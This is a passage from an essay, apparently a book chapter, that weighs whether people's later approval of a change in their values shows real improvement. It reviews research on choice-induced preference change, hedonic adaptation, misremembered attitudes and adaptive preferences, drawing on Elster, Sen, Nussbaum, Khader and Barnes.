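Economists have looked for the effect in choices that involve real money. In *Does choice change preferences?*, Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021) first had participants choose between a target lottery and one that was plainly better or worse. For example, the target might offer a 32% chance of £4.70 and otherwise £1.50. Some participants compared it with a lottery that had the same prizes but only a 27% chance of the larger one, so they chose the target. For others, the alternative offered a 37% chance, so they rejected the target. This let the experimenters decide at random who would choose the target, without deceiving anyone.

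Participants then chose between the target and a new lottery that was neither plainly better nor plainly worse, such as one that paid £3.70 with a 38% chance and £1.70 otherwise. If choosing something makes people like it more, those who had chosen the target before should have picked it more often than those who had rejected it. But among the 586 people in the main analysis, the two groups picked the targets almost equally often, with averages of 6.05 times out of eight for those who had chosen them before and 6.02 for those who had rejected them. The study was large enough to have a good chance of detecting an effect half as big as Enisman and colleagues' estimate.

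The two results are compatible. People who take a 32% chance of a prize over a 27% chance of the same prize give nothing up, so they have nothing to justify. Alós-Ferrer and Granic acknowledge that the effect might need a real trade-off, which they deliberately left out of their first round. Lotteries also have stated odds and prizes, so people have less room to reinterpret them than they would a poster. The experiment therefore counts against the idea that choosing always increases liking, but it is weaker evidence about choices in which people sacrifice something, as they do in most large changes in their lives.

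### Arguing for a view one does not hold

The other classic test of cognitive dissonance is the induced-compliance experiment, in which students write an essay in favour of something they oppose, such as higher tuition fees. The experimenter reminds some of them that they are free to refuse and simply tells the others to begin. On the standard theory, students who felt free to refuse cannot blame the experimenter for what they wrote, so they should reduce their discomfort by shifting their views towards the essay's position.

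Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues repeated the experiment in 39 laboratories in 19 countries (*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, 2024). They recruited 4,898 participants and included 3,822 in the main analysis. A third group, also free to refuse, wrote about other policies the university might examine. Afterwards everyone rated the unpopular proposal from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree).

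The predicted effect of freedom did not appear. Students who had been free to refuse rated the proposal 2.60 on average, and students who had simply received instructions rated it 2.66 (d = −0.03). The manipulation had worked, since the first group reported feeling much freer to decline. Both groups were more favourable than the students who wrote about other policies, who rated the proposal 2.14 (d = 0.26 between them and the free essay writers). Arguing for the proposal therefore seemed to change attitudes, but only by about half a point, and most students still opposed it.

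Vaidis and colleagues consider several possible explanations for the remaining effect, including that acting against one's views causes dissonance with or without a free choice, and that students persuaded themselves by thinking up arguments. The essay writers reported more discomfort than the comparison group. But among those who were free to refuse, the more uncomfortable students were less favourable to the proposal, which fits poorly with the idea that people change their minds to relieve discomfort.

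Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones, who defend dissonance theory, replied that the students without a choice had still felt moderately free, so both groups may have experienced dissonance. Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the illusion of choice to actual control*, reanalysed the data according to how free each student reported feeling. Among the students who argued for the unpopular proposal, only those who reported feeling very free had shifted their attitudes towards it.

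In *When Replication Fails* (2024), Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues replied for the replication team. They found nine earlier studies in which people in the low-choice group felt even freer, yet whose authors still claimed support for the theory. They also pointed out that Pauer and colleagues' result is a correlation. A student who strongly opposes higher fees may feel less free while writing in their favour and also be harder to persuade, without either causing the other. Sleegers and colleagues also examined 104 studies that used the essay task. Apart from their own, these studies averaged about 17 people per condition, and none was preregistered.

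The replication is much stronger evidence than those small studies, and it makes a large effect of free choice in this experiment unlikely. It does not overturn Enisman and colleagues' result, which comes from a different experiment. The surviving effect, that of producing arguments, may matter more for judging later approval than the effect of free choice. Converts give testimony, and emigrants explain to their relatives why they left. If producing arguments moves people towards a conclusion, years of defending a decision could increase their approval of it, however freely they made it.

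### Defending a choice one did not make

People can also defend choices they never made. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2013), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 40 participants pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than a third of the swaps, even counting people who said only at the end that something had seemed odd. In the other cases, they gave reasons for preferring the face they had rejected.

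Many then kept the new preference. When participants saw the same pairs again, they repeated their original choice 93% of the time if there had been no swap, 57% if there had been one, and 44% if there had been one they hadn't noticed. They also rated the swapped-in faces higher at the end of the session, when they saw each face alone. A second experiment showed that looking at the rejected face for longer was not enough to explain the effect. The effect seems to depend on believing that one chose the face, perhaps together with having given reasons for it.

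Johansson and colleagues cite related experiments on moral opinions and voting intentions. In the experiment on moral opinions, people noticed only about half of the reversals, though the questions were prominent in Swedish public debate at the time. A reversed moral opinion is closer to a change of values than a reversed preference between faces is. The result does mean that a fluent and sincere explanation is weak evidence of why someone originally made a choice, though not that people have no moral views. If a convert gives excellent reasons for converting, a listener can assess them but should not assume that they motivated the conversion.

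### From posters and snacks to ways of life

Participants in these experiments usually judged a poster by much the same taste before and after choosing it. Someone whose values have changed also judges by a new standard, so any effect of choosing adds to self-ratification. The experiments cannot show the size of the combined effect.

Choosing may increase later approval more in life than in the laboratory. Someone who leaves a religion may lose friends and cannot easily go back, so they have much more to justify than someone who has passed up a poster. But people also live with the results of large decisions, and someone in a bad marriage sees daily evidence that they chose badly. We also don't know how long the effect lasts. Sharot and colleagues reported that it persisted for three years, but Izuma and Murayama doubt that the comparison was adequate, partly because Sharot and colleagues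 reported no significant difference from the control condition at the later date.

Chen and Risen's artefact also has a counterpart outside the laboratory. People who emigrate probably liked the idea more than those who stayed, even if both would have called themselves undecided. If the emigrants are happier abroad than the others would have been, some of that difference comes from preferences they had before they left. An interviewer might think emigrating created a love of the new country when it only revealed one. The approval that comes from these earlier preferences is worth more than the approval that choosing produced, because it indicates that the move suited values they already had.

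The table below shows roughly how an effect of the size Enisman and colleagues found would change the value of approval as evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that without the effect of choosing, 80% of people would approve of an improvement and 30% would approve of drift. Suppose also that people approve when their overall feeling about the change passes a certain level, that these feelings follow a bell curve, and that choosing makes everyone's feeling more favorable by the same amount. As before, improvement and drift start out equally likely.

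| Lift from having chosen | Approval if improvement | Approval if drift | Likelihood ratio of approval | Chance of improvement after approval | Chance of improvement after regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.30 | 2.67 | 73% | 22% |
| 0.40 standard deviations | 0.89 | 0.45 | 1.98 | 66% | 16% |
| 0.80 standard deviations | 0.95 | 0.61 | 1.56 | 61% | 11% |

A lift of 0.40 raises approval after drift from 30% to 45%. It raises approval after improvement by less, because most of those people would have approved anyway. Approval therefore becomes weaker evidence of improvement, though it is still some evidence. Regret becomes stronger evidence of drift, because the person regrets the change despite having a motive to defend it.

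The middle row may exaggerate the effect. The experiments measured a shift between two similar items, relative to how much such shifts vary from person to person, and a feeling about a whole way of life may move less. The bottom row covers the opposite possibility, that a decision involving sacrifice has twice the effect of choosing a poster. Even then, approval after drift reaches only 61%. To raise it from 30% to 90%, choosing would have to lift people's feelings by about 1.8 standard deviations, more than four times Enisman and colleagues' estimate. So if nearly everyone approves of a change for the worse, the act of choosing is unlikely to be the main reason. New standards, new attachments and getting used to circumstances are more plausible causes, and people can get used to circumstances they never chose.

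The discount should also depend on how the person came to change. It should be larger for someone who agonised between two careers, gave up a good one and has defended the decision ever since. Someone whose values changed gradually, without a decision, has no choice to justify, so their approval needs no discount of this kind.

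## Allowing for getting used to things and for faulty memory

People can come to accept a way of life they never chose. Psychologists call this hedonic adaptation, the weakening of feelings about a circumstance, good or bad, as it becomes familiar. Suppose a woman moves abroad for her husband's job, hates the first winter and hardly notices the fifth. She then tells her sister that the move was good for her. She may mean that her life has improved, or only that she has stopped minding the move.

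Her answer also depends on memory, because to call the move an improvement she has to compare her present life with one she can only remember. If she remembers her old life as worse than it was, she may approve of a change that left her no better off.

### How far people adapt

In 1978, Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman published the best-known study of adaptation. They interviewed 22 winners of the Illinois state lottery, a comparison group of 22 people from the same areas who had not won, and 29 people paralysed in recent accidents. On a scale from 0 to 5, average ratings of present happiness were 4.0 for the winners, 3.8 for the comparison group and 3.0 for the accident victims. The winners also took less pleasure than the comparison group in ordinary things such as eating breakfast or talking with a friend.

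The accident victims in the study were clearly less happy than the lottery winners, though their average was above the middle of the scale. People often wrongly cite the study as proof that the two groups end up equally happy. The similarity between the winners and the comparison group is only weak evidence that winning made no difference to happiness. With 22 people in each group, researchers would miss a real difference of half a standard deviation more often than they would find it. No one had measured the participants' happiness before the win or the accident.

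Later researchers used panel studies, in which interviewers question the same people year after year. In 2007, the psychologist Richard Lucas reported on 679 people in a German panel and 272 in a British one who had become disabled. Their life satisfaction fell by 0.40 to 1.27 standard deviations and recovered little over the following years. Lucas and colleagues had earlier found that, on average, Germans who lost their jobs did not fully regain their former satisfaction even after finding new work. In a newer lottery study, Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed Swedish players 5 to 22 years after the draw. Winners of large prizes were still more satisfied with their lives, with no sign of the effect fading, though the effects on happiness and mental health were smaller. According to Replication Index (2026), adaptation theory cannot explain couples who live happily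 together for fifty years.

However, people do adapt a great deal to some conditions. *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility* (Loewenstein and Ubel, 2008) describes a study in which dialysis patients and healthy people recorded their mood for a week whenever a device they carried beeped, which it did at random times. The two groups' moods differed only slightly. Loewenstein and Ubel also checked whether patients exaggerated their happiness to researchers. They telephoned people with Parkinson's disease and told half of them that the call came from their clinic and the rest that it was a general survey of local people. Both groups reported the same life satisfaction.

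Adaptation makes people more content after a change for the worse and less delighted after a change for the better, so contentment becomes weaker evidence of improvement over time. Suppose, for illustration, that soon after a change, 90% of people whose values improved are content, compared with 30% of those whose values drifted, a likelihood ratio of 3. Five years later, the figures might be 80% and 65%, a ratio of about 1.2. If improvement and drift were equally likely at the outset, early contentment would raise the chance of improvement from 50% to 75%, while later contentment would raise it only to 55%.

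First impressions can also mislead, since a convert's first months may be happy because everything is new, and a good change can be miserable at first. But the panel results suggest that the ratio often stays above 1. Since many people never fully get used to unemployment or disability, contentment that lasts ten years is some evidence that a change did no serious harm to the person's own life, though it is no evidence about harm to anyone else.

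### Coping that people do not foresee

People usually know whether an event will please or upset them. They are worse at judging how much, according to Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2022), a summary of research on how people predict their feelings. They tend to overestimate how strong their feelings will be and how long they will last, which Wilson and Gilbert (2005), in *Affective forecasting*, call the impact bias. One cause is that people picture the event and forget everything else that will occupy them. Another is that they do not foresee how quickly they will make sense of what happened, especially if it was bad.

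In 1998, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues named this second cause immune neglect. They called people's habits of explaining away bad events and finding consolation a psychological immune system, which works largely unnoticed. In six studies, people overestimated how long they would feel bad after events such as a breakup, an election defeat or rejection by an employer. In one study, assistant professors expected that being denied tenure, a permanent post, would make them unhappy for years. But academics who had been denied tenure were not reliably less happy than those who had received it.

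This matters for later approval because people who do not notice their own coping may credit their contentment to something else. An academic who leaves her university expecting to be miserable, and finds she is fine, may conclude that leaving was the right thing to do. Gilbert and colleagues tested a version of this mistake in *The Illusion of External Agency* (2000). Participants who had talked themselves into liking an outcome were especially likely to believe that someone else had wisely or kindly arranged it. A person who feels unexpectedly at peace after a religious conversion might make the same inference.

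People also cope better with what they cannot undo. Gilbert and Ebert (2002), in *Decisions and Revisions*, let photography students choose which of their prints to keep. Students who had the option of changing their minds later liked their prints less than those who did not. The students had not expected the option to make any difference, and in a further study most participants preferred to have it.

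If the same is true of larger decisions, parenthood and permanent surgery will attract more approval than a trial period in a new city, even if they are no better for the people concerned. Someone comparing testimonies should therefore ask whether each person could have gone back. An emigrant who has kept her old flat and her old job offer, and still says she is glad she left, has had less help from necessity than one who sold everything. (Contentment among people who never had a decent alternative is a further problem, which involves more than getting used to things.)

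### Current and former colostomy patients

A study of colostomy patients gives a reason to doubt that people who have lived both before and after a change are well placed to compare the two. The idea that they should be follows from John Stuart Mill's view that people who have experienced two pleasures are the competent judges of which is better. In a colostomy, surgeons bring the bowel to an opening in the abdomen so that waste passes into a bag. They can later reverse some colostomies, so some people have lived without one, with one and then without one again.

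In *Misremembering colostomies*, Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006) surveyed 195 patients by post, 100 of whom had had their colostomies reversed, and 567 members of the public over the internet. They used the time trade-off method, in which respondents imagine that they have ten years to live with a colostomy and say how many months they would give up to live the rest with normal bowel function. Loewenstein and Ubel report that the median current patient would give up 18 of the 120 months. That leaves 102 months, so such a patient values a year with a colostomy at 0.85 of a healthy year.

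Former patients valued life with a colostomy much less than current patients did, although both groups had experienced it. The former patients' valuations were close to those of the public, most of whom had presumably never had a colostomy. Smith and colleagues suggest that the former patients misremembered their experience and relied instead on a theory about how a colostomy must have affected their lives.

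Another possible explanation is that patients who expect a reversal never settle into life with a colostomy, so former patients may be accurately remembering a worse time. In *Happily Hopeless*, Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues followed patients for six months, starting a week after surgery, and found that those with permanent colostomies adapted while those with temporary ones did not. People may also have different cases in mind when they rate a condition. For that reason, *It must be awful for them* (2006), a study of illness ratings, warns against concluding simply that patients overvalue a condition or that outsiders undervalue it. To separate faulty memory from bad experience, researchers would need to compare patients' ratings while they had the colostomy with the same patients' ratings after the reversal.

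Whichever explanation is right, current patients would give a rosier account than former ones. Most people who testify about a change of values are like the current patients in that they still live with the change. Converts who left and emigrants who went home are harder to find and may judge more harshly, but the colostomy study gives no reason to assume that they are more accurate.

Current colostomy patients reported moods similar to those of people without colostomies, but the median patient would still give up 15% of their remaining life to be rid of the condition. They had got used to it without coming to prefer it. In another study that Loewenstein and Ubel describe, people rated life with paraplegia or an amputation more favourably after thinking about how their feelings about past events had faded. But the same exercise did not change how much life people would give up in a time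 trade-off to avoid such conditions. People apparently care about what they can do as well as how they feel.

Asking people what they would give up to have their old life back is a better way to detect mere adaptation than asking whether they are content. The woman who moved for her husband's job might be cheerful and still give a year's salary to be home. If she would give nothing, adaptation alone is a less likely explanation of her approval, although she may be judging by standards she acquired abroad.

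### Misremembered opinions

PsyBlog's *Our Secret Attitude Changes* describes a 1973 experiment in which George Goethals and Richard Reckman asked high-school students for their opinions on social issues, including the busing of children to integrate schools. Around two weeks later, they put the students into discussion groups with others who shared their view of busing. Each group also included someone working for the experimenters, who argued persuasively for the opposite view. Many students changed their minds. The experimenters then asked the students what they had originally thought.

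*Telling More Than We Can Know*, a review by Nisbett and Wilson (1977), describes an experiment in which students discussed busing. Those who had opposed it remembered being much more favourable than they had been, and those who had supported it remembered opposing it. A control group that had not taken part in the discussions recalled its views correctly. The students who had changed their minds said that the discussion had made little difference or had confirmed what they already believed. They had good reason to be careful, because the experimenters had reminded them that their answers would be checked against the original questionnaire.

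A single discussion of busing is very different from a change in someone's deepest commitments, and people probably remember strong, long-held convictions better. But the same error could easily affect judgements of value change. Suppose Anna, the former meat-eater, now recalls that she always felt uneasy about farm animals. If she did, she has developed a concern she already had, and her earlier self might have agreed with her. If she did not, she has replaced one value with another and forgotten that she used to disagree, so her approval would wrongly seem to have her earlier self's support. Large groups can make this mistake too, as when residents of Stockholm forgot what they had thought of the city's congestion charge before it began.

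### Improvement by recalling a worse past

In other experiments, people exaggerate how much they have changed. In *Getting What You Want by Revising What You Had* (1984), Michael Conway and Michael Ross had students rate their study skills, then assigned them either to a course on those skills or to a waiting list for it. Afterwards, students who had taken the course remembered their original skills as worse than they had rated them at the time, while those on the waiting list showed no such bias. The course had not improved anyone's grades, but its students could still sincerely report that they had got better, because they now remembered starting from a lower level.

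In 1989 Ross proposed an explanation that covers both this result and the busing experiment. People rarely recall an old attitude directly, but start from what they think now and adjust it according to their beliefs about whether such things change. Most of us assume that our opinions are stable, so we conclude that we used to think what we think now. Someone who has just finished a course assumes that it worked, and so imagines having been less capable before it. Smith and colleagues give the same kind of explanation for the former colostomy patients.

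If Ross is right, the danger is greatest when a group tells its members what they were like before they joined. Many religious and therapeutic groups do this, and so does the army that the lazy recruit thinks of joining. Members who have learned to describe their former lives as empty or selfish may come to remember them that way.

Some people see themselves as improved without taking any course. In *From Chump to Champ* (2001), Anne Wilson and Ross found that people tend to describe their past selves as inferior to their present selves. They also followed students over time and found that the students thought they had improved, even though their ratings on each occasion showed no improvement. Wilson and Ross think people belittle their past selves partly to feel better about who they are now.

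*Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction* (Harris and Busseri, 2019) makes a larger comparison, using a long-running survey of American adults. On three occasions about nine years apart, 2,390 people rated their lives from 0 (the worst possible) to 10 (the best possible). On the second occasion, they also rated their lives ten years earlier, from memory, and the lives they expected to have in ten years.

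| What people rated | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Life at the first survey, rated at the time | 7.91 |
| Life ten years ago, recalled at the second survey | 7.45 |
| Life at the second survey, rated at the time | 7.98 |
| Life in ten years, predicted at the second survey | 8.20 |
| Life at the third survey, rated at the time | 7.94 |

At the second survey, people believed their lives had improved by 0.53 points, but the ratings they gave at each survey showed a gain of 0.07. Nearly nine-tenths of the perceived improvement therefore came from remembering the past as worse than they had rated it. About 44% of people underrated their past, 24% overrated it, and the rest were accurate. Adults aged 60 and over were accurate on average.

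Studies of patients are just as mixed. In *Breast cancer survivors' recollection of their quality of life*, on seven of ten scales, women remembered their starting condition as worse than they had reported at the time. They had rated their ability to do work and daily activities at about 72 out of 100, but remembered it as 41. But hip and knee patients recalled their health before surgery almost exactly as they had reported it, according to *Agreement between retrospectively and contemporaneously collected patient-reported outcome measures*.

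Evidence about values themselves is scarcer. In *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017) asked young adults twice about their personality and how important ten values were to them. One group of 155 answered a year apart, and another of 203 answered four months apart, before and after leaving college. The first group remembered more improvement than their earlier answers supported. The second group did not, and the average bias across all the measures was close to zero. Wilson and Ross's pattern may depend on the person and the length of time. Molouki and colleagues counted a rise in the importance of nearly every value as an improvement, because people in a separate sample had said they would be pleased by one. That standard rests on popular opinion, so it can't settle whether anyone's values really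 got better.

### Believing that one has finished changing

Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, argue that people of every age believe they have now become who they will always be. They surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, most of them through the website of a French television programme. Some participants reported how much they had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change over the next ten. Quoidbach and colleagues compared, for example, the predictions of thirty-year-olds with the memories of forty-year-olds.

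People predicted less change over the next ten years than people ten years older remembered over the past ten. This held for personality (7,519 people), core values (2,717) and preferences such as favourite food or best friend (7,130). The difference was largest for values, where whether people were remembering or predicting accounted for roughly a fifth of the variation in their answers, compared with about 2% for personality. In a smaller study, people would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, while others would pay only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years earlier.

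A person who makes this mistake will trust their own approval too much. They may know that at twenty they were sure of different values, yet see no reason to treat their current judgment as provisional. If they expected to change as much again, they might wonder whether a later self would approve of the values they now use to judge the past.

The size of the illusion is in doubt, however. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that Quoidbach and colleagues had relied on memories of change, which could be wrong. For personality, Quoidbach and colleagues had found that remembered change was about as large as the change measured in a separate survey that followed people over time. But that survey used a different questionnaire, and the researchers made no such check for values.

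Another objection is statistical. The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, cited by the science writer Berreby, pointed out that a person can expect to change without being able to predict any particular change. Suppose each of your five favourite things has a 30% chance of being different in ten years. Your best guess for each is that it will stay the same, so you would predict no changes, even though an average of 1.5 of the five will change. Quoidbach and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection by asking another 1,163 people how much they had changed or would change "as a person". They found the same difference, but again by comparing predictions with memories.

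Dated records have not ended the dispute. Harris and Busseri found that only 36% of the people in the American survey expected too little change in their life satisfaction, while 38% were accurate and 26% expected too much. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, reanalysed the survey and found that people did underestimate how much their satisfaction would change, up or down, by an average of 0.15 points. Harris and Busseri (2020) replied that the direction of a change matters as well as its size.

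In both that reanalysis and Molouki and colleagues' study, which also found that people underestimated future change, the researchers counted slight day-to-day differences in people's answers to the same question as real change. Predictions contain less of this noise because people make them in the same sitting as their current ratings. The illusion may therefore be real but smaller than it looks.

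### Using diaries and dated records

Anything a person wrote before the change, such as letters, diaries or old questionnaires, helps in judging how much weight to give their later approval. Friends who took part in the arguments of the time can help too. Someone who expects to change could also write down now how satisfied they are, what they care about most and what they think of the values they may acquire. These notes are most useful if they are concrete, because "I see my brothers every week and would hate to lose that" will be easier to compare with a later life than a rating of 7 out of 10.

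People may use a rating scale differently after a change, which makes their ratings harder to compare. Loewenstein and Ubel report that older people interpret "perfect health" differently from younger people and so see less decline in their own health. One remedy is to have people rate other things on the same scale. Loewenstein, Ubel and their colleagues asked patients with diabetes or emphysema, and people without these illnesses, to rate 26 other circumstances, from dandruff to quadriplegia. The patients used the scale as the others did but still rated their own illness as less bad than the others did, so a shift in the scale could not explain the difference.

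Records made during the change are useful too. If the woman who moved abroad wrote home every month, letters describing new friends and absorbing work would be better evidence of improvement than letters that simply mentioned the cold less and less. Her old letters might also remind her that she had been happy before she left, but that would correct only her memory, not the standards she now judges by. Similarly, Anna could find from a diary that she used to eat lamb without any unease, and might conclude only that she had been more callous than she remembered.

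## Checking whether people approve because they had no alternative

People can get used to a way of life even if they are free to leave it, but those who never had a decent alternative may also stop wanting what they cannot have. Philosophers call a preference shaped in this way by limited options an adaptive preference. A person can sincerely hold such a preference and approve of their life because of it, even though they would have wanted something else if they had had more options.

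### The fox and the grapes

The social theorist Jon Elster gave the problem its usual name in *Sour Grapes* (1983, reissued 2016). In the fable, a starving fox sees ripe grapes, can't reach them, and declares them too green to eat. Suppose someone now bars him from the vineyard. A utilitarian who judges policies by how well they satisfy people's wants would count no loss, because the fox doesn't want the grapes. Elster objects that the fox's indifference can hardly justify keeping him out, since he stopped wanting the grapes only because he was sure he would never get them.

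The fox in the fable also falsely believes that the grapes are sour, which tasting one would correct. In the harder case, he has no false belief but has lost his desire for the grapes. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that, for Elster, people lose such desires without being aware of it, as a way of escaping the discomfort of wanting something they can't have.

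Elster contrasts this with character planning, in which people reshape their desires on purpose. A Stoic might decide that craving wealth causes misery and train herself to stop. She knows what she is doing and could give her reasons, and Elster sees nothing suspect in the result. He also thinks the two processes tend to produce different attitudes. In a disappointing marriage, someone who adjusts unconsciously will usually dwell on the faults of the people who turned them down, while someone who reshapes their desires on purpose will usually learn to appreciate the spouse they have.

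To distinguish learning from adaptation, Elster considers what would happen if the options changed back. Suppose a man moves from a village to a city and comes to prefer city life. If he has learned what a city offers, he will still prefer it after he has to go home, but if he has only adapted, he will soon prefer the village again. Elster proposes that a preference is autonomous, meaning the person's own, only if a change in the available options would never reverse it. The fox's preference can meet this standard if he merely loses interest in grapes he can't reach, but not if he prefers eating them when he can and going without when he can't.

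Approval that would reverse if the person had an alternative is very poor evidence of improvement, since they would have approved of almost anything they were stuck with. Longing can also mislead. Elster describes people who want things because they can't have them and lose interest once they can, so someone who longs for a life they can't have might not choose it if they could.

### Contentment among deprived people

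The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen used the problem to argue against measuring welfare by happiness or satisfied desire. In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, Sen (1987) says that deprived people may fail to complain because they are used to inequality, unaware that society could change, hopeless about their own circumstances, or convinced that the established order is right. Such people have reason to enjoy small mercies and want only what they can get, because this spares them disappointment. Their hunger and illness will then hardly show up in a measure of happiness.

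These causes call for different checks. If people approve because they don't know that things could be different, information may be enough to change their verdict. People who have no hope of change need to see a real opportunity for it. People who accept the existing order as right may still approve of it when they have both the information and the opportunity.

Sen adds that resignation can make deprivation worse. He treats a household as a group whose members cooperate to produce food and income but compete over how to share them. A member who places little value on her own well-being will tend to get a smaller share. Observers of rural India have often reported that a woman there may answer a question about her own welfare by describing how her family is doing. She might look content in a satisfaction survey even though this attitude could help keep her underfed.

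Sen therefore proposes to judge how well off people are by what they can do and be, such as whether they can eat enough, avoid preventable disease, read, and appear in public without shame. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum goes further and lists ten capabilities, arguing that a just society must secure a minimum level of each for everyone.

Nussbaum's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options* describes Vasanti, an Indian woman who stayed for years with a violent husband. She thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also part of a woman's lot. She eventually left him and now helps other battered women report their cases to the police. The paper also describes women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh who had no electricity, teachers or bus service and did not complain, because they had never known anything else. After a government programme encouraged them to discuss their conditions, they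 began to protest and to ask for clean water and a health visitor. Their satisfaction fell just as they became more likely to get these things, so anyone judging by satisfaction alone would have called the programme a failure.

Vasanti seems to have changed her view of what a husband may do to his wife. But the women in Andhra Pradesh might have preferred clean water all along and kept quiet because they didn't know that anyone could supply it. If so, they learned a fact, and their values stayed the same.

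### The widows of Singur

The best-known evidence that deprived people understate their deprivation comes from a health survey that the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine (Lal and Seal 1949, *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*). Sen used its figures for widows and widowers in a 1984 essay, *Rights and Capabilities*, and Nussbaum repeated them in a passage reproduced in Pomona College's course notes on the two philosophers. According to that passage, 45.6% of the widowers ranked their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 2.5% of the widows, none of whom chose "indifferent".

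Other accounts of Sen's essay give 48.5% as the widowers' total for both answers and 45.6% as the share who chose "indifferent" alone. Those figures are probably right, because they compare the 45.6% with the 0% of widows who gave that answer. Either way, the gap between widowers and widows is more than forty percentage points.

The meaning of the gap is less clear. Nussbaum bases her conclusion that the widows were in worse health than they said on the fact that widows in India tend to be short of food and care, not on medical findings about these women. When nobody gives a particular answer, there is also reason to doubt how the interviewers asked the question and whether the women answered for themselves. A student mentioned in the Pomona notes suggested that the women might have had other priorities, and so might not have been mistaken about their needs.

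The pattern has not held everywhere since. In India's National Sample Survey of 2004, older widows reported about 13% more illness than older widowers. But Sen also compared Indian states, in the *British Medical Journal* in 2002. People in Kerala, which had the longest life expectancy, reported much more illness than people in Bihar, where lives were shorter and schooling and medical care much scarcer. Kerala's residents presumably recognised more of their ailments as treatable.

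In 2009, S. V. Subramanian and colleagues tested whether deprivation stops people within India from noticing or reporting bad health. Poorer and less educated Indians generally reported more bad health than others, though they should have reported less if deprivation had this effect. Low expectations may distort comparisons between places with very different schooling and medicine, but they don't seem to hide the disadvantage of the poor completely.

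### Rival accounts of the fault

Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with adaptive preferences. Elster argues that they lack autonomy because they are formed by a process the person did not control. This account seems to cover too much. A pianist whose hands are too small for a concert career might come, without noticing, to prefer teaching, and few people would distrust her contentment for that reason. The account may also cover too little. A woman might become malnourished because she deliberately eats less than her sons, planning for them to grow strong and support her in old age.

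In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader argues that adaptive preferences are faulty because they harm the people who hold them. She counts a preference as adaptive if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, the person formed it in circumstances that were bad for flourishing, and we believe the person might give it up after examining it and living in better circumstances. The pianist's preference does not meet the first of these conditions, while the hungry mother's may meet all three. Khader doubts that people with adaptive preferences generally lack autonomy, and worries that calling them non-autonomous invites others to take over their decisions. She wants development workers to discuss a suspected adaptive preference with the people who hold it before trying to change anything.

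Khader's third condition includes a prediction that events could disprove, much like Elster's. Her first condition requires a standard of flourishing that doesn't depend on the person's approval. Such a standard is easy enough to supply for food or physical safety. But people who disagree about whether a devout life is better than an ambitious one will also disagree about which life counts as flourishing, so the definition can't settle their dispute.

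Some philosophers have defended adaptive preferences by testing whether people endorse them on reflection. This test could avoid any such standard, but it brings back the problem of self-ratification, since a person who has thoroughly adapted will probably endorse the result.

Rosa Terlazzo argues in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* (2017) that a preference can be good for its holder from one point in time and objectionable from another. Her argument relies on transformative experiences, through which people learn what they could not have known beforehand and also come to value different things. Suppose a girl has no chance of schooling and grows into a woman devoted to her household and her prayers. A university place might now do less for her than the life she has, because that life suits the person she has become. But with schooling, the girl could have become someone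 devoted to other things and might have had a better life, so from her position the change was a loss.

If Terlazzo is right, an adviser can believe the woman when she says her life suits her and still tell another girl to stay at school. The woman's approval is good evidence about what would benefit her now but, like the gladness of Harman's young mother, it does little to show which of two futures would have been better.

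### The case for taking people at their word

Many people resent the suggestion that they have adapted to having no alternative, and with some reason. If critics count complaints as proof of deprivation, and contentment as proof that deprivation has warped people's minds, no one can give evidence against their theory. The critics are also often richer and more powerful than the people whose views they discount.

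In *Minds of Their Own* (2002), the philosopher Uma Narayan objects to treating women in traditional communities as dupes of patriarchy. Narayan discusses women of the Sufi Pirzada community in Delhi, who live in partial seclusion and veil outside the home. They said that veiling was uncomfortable and that seclusion had limited their schooling and movements. They also valued the modesty and social standing these customs brought, and knew that a woman who broke with them would face severe consequences. Narayan says such women choose a bundle of things they can't separate. An observer who sees only that they veil might conclude that they like every part of the bundle.

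The economist Bina Agarwal made a related criticism of Sen in 1997. Women who openly comply with an unequal household often resist it covertly, for instance by hiding savings. Agarwal takes this as evidence that many of them understand their own interests and comply because open defiance would leave them worse off. Such women have no adaptive preference to correct. They have accepted the best terms available, and better options would help them more than consciousness-raising.

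Sen's sources show how much those options matter. Zarina Bhatty studied women who made cheap cigarettes in Allahabad. Most said their families treated them better because they earned money, and many thought women should have an income of their own. Maria Mies found much less benefit among the lace makers of Narsapur, who worked at home and whose lace sold on the world market. They saw their work as a supplement to their husbands' work, so they were in a poor position to bargain over pay.

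Elizabeth Barnes, a philosopher who writes about disability, argues that critics misuse the idea of adaptive preference when they dismiss disabled people's testimony. Many disabled people say that they live well and don't wish to be otherwise. Critics usually reply that these people have made the best of a bad situation. Barnes points out that plenty of women would rather be women than men, even in societies that treat women worse, and nobody dismisses that preference as adaptive. To treat disability differently, a critic must already believe that it makes life worse. But the testimony was supposed to be evidence on that question, so the critic can't dismiss it by assuming the answer. In *The Minority Body* (2016), Barnes concludes that disabled people deserve the trust we ordinarily give people who describe their own lives.

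Barnes seems right that the label "adaptive" proves nothing by itself. But a person's approval may still be weak evidence, since some people would say they were content with almost any life. One way to check is to see whether the person complains about other things. Disabled people who value their lives often object strongly to inaccessible buildings, to pain or to the way officials treat them. When someone criticises this readily, their approval isn't automatic, so it deserves more weight.

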